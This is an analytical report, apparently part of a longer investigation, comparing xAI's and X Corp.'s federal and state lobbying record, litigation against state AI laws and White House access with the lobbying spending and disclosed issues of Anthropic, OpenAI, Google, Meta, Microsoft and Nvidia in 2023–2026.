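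By April 2026, Musk's companies had met with "mixed success" in trying to block state AI laws, according to *Musk's legal fight against US state AI laws grows* (Miller, 2026). Later that month, the Colorado case brought at least a temporary gain. xAI and the state's attorney general asked the court to pause the suit while lawmakers considered replacing the law, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI in the meantime. This account comes from *xAI vs. Colorado* (ChatAI, 2026), on a minor AI news site, so it would be worth checking against the court filings.

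None of this litigation counts as federal lobbying. The US Justice Department took xAI's side in the Colorado case, but their conversations about it would probably be exempt too, because the Act excludes communications about a court case with an agency responsible for that case. The exclusion would not cover an appeal to White House staff to get the department involved, but there is no sign that xAI made one.

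State lobbying appears in state registers, and the known entries again name Musk's other companies rather than xAI. The Revolving Door Project found two registered X Corp. lobbyists in Tennessee and one in Mississippi in 2026. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued over air pollution and missing permits at xAI's plants in both states. The lobbyists may be working on these plants, since X Corp. runs a social network and has no obvious reason to single out those two states, but the project's profile does not describe their work.

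In Texas, Musk's companies had 12 registered lobbyists during the 2025 legislative session, their largest number since 2021. According to a Texas Newsroom investigation published by ProPublica (2025), eight worked for SpaceX and four for Tesla, one of whom also represented X Corp. Their combined pay for the year was between about $400,000 and nearly $1 million. They took public positions on 13 bills, but Texas does not require lobbyists to disclose which bills they discuss in private. Even a full search of the state's records might therefore not show whether any of the 12 worked on AI.

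### Whether access replaced lobbying

The Revolving Door Project argues that Musk kept his influence over White House AI policy after he left government. It notes that he spent at least $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, and that federal agencies then agreed to buy his company's chatbot. This implies that xAI had little need for registered lobbyists when its founder could speak to the president himself. His campaign spending would not appear in lobbying records because the contribution reports required under the Act cover only registrants and their lobbyists, though campaign finance records do show such spending.

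Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a White House where AI policy can depend on whoever spoke to the president last, so one phone call could matter more than a year of meetings with congressional staff. Musk still has access to the president. He sat next to Trump at a White House lunch for AI executives in September 2026, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also attended, so Musk was not the only AI executive with access.

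Access also did not bring xAI much business from civilian agencies. Reuters examined the government's 2025 inventories of AI use and found more than 400 entries that named a vendor. Only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's. The inventories leave out the Pentagon and most national security work, and many entries name no vendor, but these omissions do not easily explain such a large gap. Even DOGE did not rely only on Grok. Its affiliates at the federal personnel office used Meta's Llama model to monitor employees' emails, according to the Revolving Door Project.

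Grok's weak sales to the government are better evidence against favouritism in purchasing than against influence on policy, because Musk could have shaped the rules for the whole industry even while failing to sell Grok. But the evidence that his personal access took the place of registered lobbying in 2024 and 2025 is mostly circumstantial. He had the opportunity and the motive, but no known record shows him pressing xAI's position on a particular federal AI policy.

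Some of the missing evidence may be in government files. In July 2026, Public Citizen requested the White House budget office's final records on Grok going back to January 2023, including any on coordination between agencies (*FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use*, 2026).

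## How the record compares with other AI developers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all filed federal lobbying reports in 2025. xAI, which won a Pentagon contract alongside them that July, has no known registration. The closest available figure for xAI is X Corp.'s $720,000 for 2025, about 23 percent of the roughly $3.1 million that Anthropic reported. X Corp.'s total also covers social media issues, so it overstates the amount spent on AI lobbying.

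Anthropic's lobbying filings name specific bills and rules on chip exports, which X Corp.'s known 2025 reports do not mention. OpenAI spent about four times as much as X Corp., but its report for the last quarter of 2025 is no more informative than X Corp.'s.

### Annual totals

The fairest comparison uses the expenses each company reported for itself, since these already include payments to outside firms. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Issue One puts its 2025 total at $2.99 million, about 70 percent more than in 2024. The three years add up to $5.01 million, which matches the Revolving Door Project's figure for the whole period.

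Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024. It reached $3.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | X Corp.'s 2025 total as a share of the company's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Unchecked | about $24 million | $26.29 million | $13.1 million | 3% |
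| Alphabet (Google's parent) | Unchecked | about $15 million | $16.62 million | about $6.5 million (Google only) | 4% |
| Microsoft | Unchecked | about $10 million | $10.1 million | about $5 million | 7% |
| Nvidia | up to $600,000 | $640,000 | $4.95 million | Unchecked | 15% |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | about $3.1 million | $3.53 million | 23% |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | $2.22 million | 24% |
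| X Corp. | about $850,000 | $720,000 | $720,000 | about $380,000 | – |
| xAI | None known | None known | None known | None known | – |

The 2025 figures for Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia come from Issue One, and the 2024 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are calculated from the percentage changes it gives. Most of the 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item based on Financial Times reporting. Google's half-year figure is not directly comparable with Alphabet's annual totals, which may include other subsidiaries.

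In 2024 X Corp. spent as much on lobbying as Anthropic and slightly more than Nvidia. Its spending then stayed flat while theirs multiplied. By the first half of 2026, X Corp.'s total was about 11 percent of Anthropic's.

The 23 percent figure for 2025 is best read as an upper limit, because almost everything in Anthropic's reports concerns AI, while much of what X Corp. lists does not. The filings give no breakdown, but if AI accounted for a quarter of X Corp.'s work, for example, the ratio would fall to about 6 percent.

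A search of only the lists of registrants could also miss any lobbying that outside firms did for xAI. Anthropic's own registration took effect only in March 2024, so its 2023 spending must have gone through outside firms, and such a search would have missed it that year.

### The rise since early 2025

At the start of 2025, OpenAI was spending more than Anthropic on federal lobbying. Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter and was well ahead by early 2026.

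| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $920,000 | $620,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.01 million | $920,000 |
| Q4 2025 | about $800,000 | $890,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| Q2 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

The first-quarter 2025 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figures come from Quartz (2026). Both companies' third-quarter 2025 figures come from Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying. OpenAI's second-quarter 2025 figure and Anthropic's fourth-quarter 2025 figure are the companies' annual totals minus the other quarters.

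By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was also spending more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026, though published totals differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61 percent on a year earlier. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian outlet 24 Orë, gives nearly $6 million and describes it as a record quarter for the three companies.

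POGO probably counts outside firms' fees twice. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, but their own reports add up to about $3.8 million. The same problem probably affects other published figures. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's spending at $1.8 million for the first half of 2025, about 50% more than the $1.18 million in the table. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025, compared with the $1.01 million the company reported. Comparing any of these higher figures with X Corp.'s own total would overstate the gap.

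### What the rivals' reports name

Anthropic's report for the third quarter of 2025 is much more specific about AI than X Corp.'s for the same quarter. Anthropic's lists the GAIN AI Act, the AI Diffusion Rule (a federal rule on exports of chips and AI models) and four of President Trump's executive orders, on AI education, data centre permits, "woke AI" in government and exports of American AI. Anthropic reported contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce, Energy and Interior departments.

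In this report, though, Anthropic wrote only "Artificial Intelligence" under health, tax and government issues, which is no more informative than X Corp.'s general entry. Anthropic's fourth-quarter report again listed the GAIN AI Act and the export rule, and added the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up federal permits for infrastructure.

OpenAI disclosed much less about its lobbying. Its report for the fourth quarter of 2025 gives $890,000 in expenses and lists AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy as topics. It names no bill and does not mention export controls or state AI laws. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments, but the report does not show what they asked for.

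OpenAI's earlier filings were more specific. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four AI bills from them, including the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which X Corp. also named in 2024, and the CREATE AI Act, Senator Martin Heinrich's bill to give researchers access to computing power and data. Tony Samp, one of the lobbyists on the account, had been a senior policy adviser to Heinrich.

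Google's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 names far more legislation than the others. The bills it lists on chips and computing include the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. It also lists the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act under a new bill number, so the proposal had returned to Congress by then. X Corp.'s report for the previous quarter did not list that bill.

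Nvidia lobbied on export control reform in the third quarter of 2025, and rival chipmaker AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Export controls were therefore a common subject for companies that make or buy advanced chips. X Corp.'s known 2025 reports do not mention them, which suggests that its lobbyists were not yet doing much work on xAI's chip supply, although two of that year's reports still need checking.

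Preemption is a less useful point of comparison. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's fourth-quarter report mentions it, even though Trump signed his order against state AI laws that quarter. Anthropic's broad entry on AI "legislation" and "policy" could cover the subject, as could OpenAI's entry on AI. Google listed H.R. 1, the budget bill that had once contained the ban on state AI laws, but did not say which part it lobbied on. The bill had become law in July without the ban, so the entry probably concerned something else. X Corp.'s omission of preemption is therefore weak evidence that it stayed out of the dispute.

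### Outside firms and public positions

Anthropic used firms with ties to both parties. The Washington Examiner reports that the company had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to Aquia Group and Continental Strategy, both founded by Republican lobbyists, and about $250,000 to Tower 19, which has Democratic ties. Congress.wiki lists $240,000 from four of Aquia's reports, which cover subjects including export controls and the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic added Fierce Government Relations and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid in the last two months of 2025, then Avenue Solutions at the start of 2026.

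OpenAI worked with the large law and lobbying firms DLA Piper and Akin Gump, according to Axios. The Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI also paid Miller Strategies $680,000 between 2023 and 2025.

A company can also pay a lobbying firm for help that does not require registration. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* cites TurbineOne, a defence AI company that used Forbes Tate Partners for AI messaging. Forbes Tate was not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so no filing disclosed the fees.

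The companies' public positions differed more than their filings show. OpenAI and Google supported the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, arguing that differing state rules would hold back innovation. Anthropic opposed the ban because it thought the country could not wait for Congress to regulate AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would benefit its own business. Anthropic and OpenAI both increased their lobbying spending that year while taking opposite sides, so higher spending does not show whether a company wants more or less regulation. xAI's position on the ban is unknown.

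### What the totals measure

Like X Corp.'s total, Meta's and Google's overstate their AI lobbying because they include work on other issues, and their sums are much larger. Google's fourth-quarter report covers at least 17 issue areas, including online advertising, immigration, broadband, taxes and the opioid crisis. Meta's lobbying in early 2026 covered privacy, encryption, cross-border data and children's safety as well as AI. Issue One counted 89 Meta lobbyists in 2025, while Public Citizen found 55 who reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. Those 55 may have spent most of their time on other subjects.

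Figures for the whole industry call for the same caution, because a single mention in a report is enough for inclusion. A company with one vague entry counts as a client just as Anthropic does. Public Citizen counted 3,570 lobbyists on these issues in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. The number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024. Microsoft had 63 such lobbyists, more than any other technology company, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91.

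In a narrower count, OpenSecrets found that 648 companies lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. The TechCrunch article reporting these figures, partly reproduced on Longterm Wiki, calls this a 141 percent increase, but the correct figure is 41 percent.

Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The estimate leaves out companies' own lobbying staff but includes a firm's full income from any report that mentions AI. All of TwinLogic Strategies' $40,000 from X Corp. would therefore count as AI lobbying, although AI was a small part of its report.

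Spending is also a poor measure of influence. Issue One argues that the technology industry's lobbying "paid off" in 2025, citing Trump's order against state AI laws. Nvidia's experience fits that view, since its spending rose almost eightfold, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, and the administration approved sales of advanced chips to China. But the timing alone doesn't prove that lobbying caused these decisions, and the Senate that year rejected the ban on state AI laws that OpenAI and Google had supported.

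A company may also spend more on lobbying because it is in trouble with the government. Anthropic's spending reached $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its filing for that quarter lists the subject. It spent even more in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced it to take models offline.
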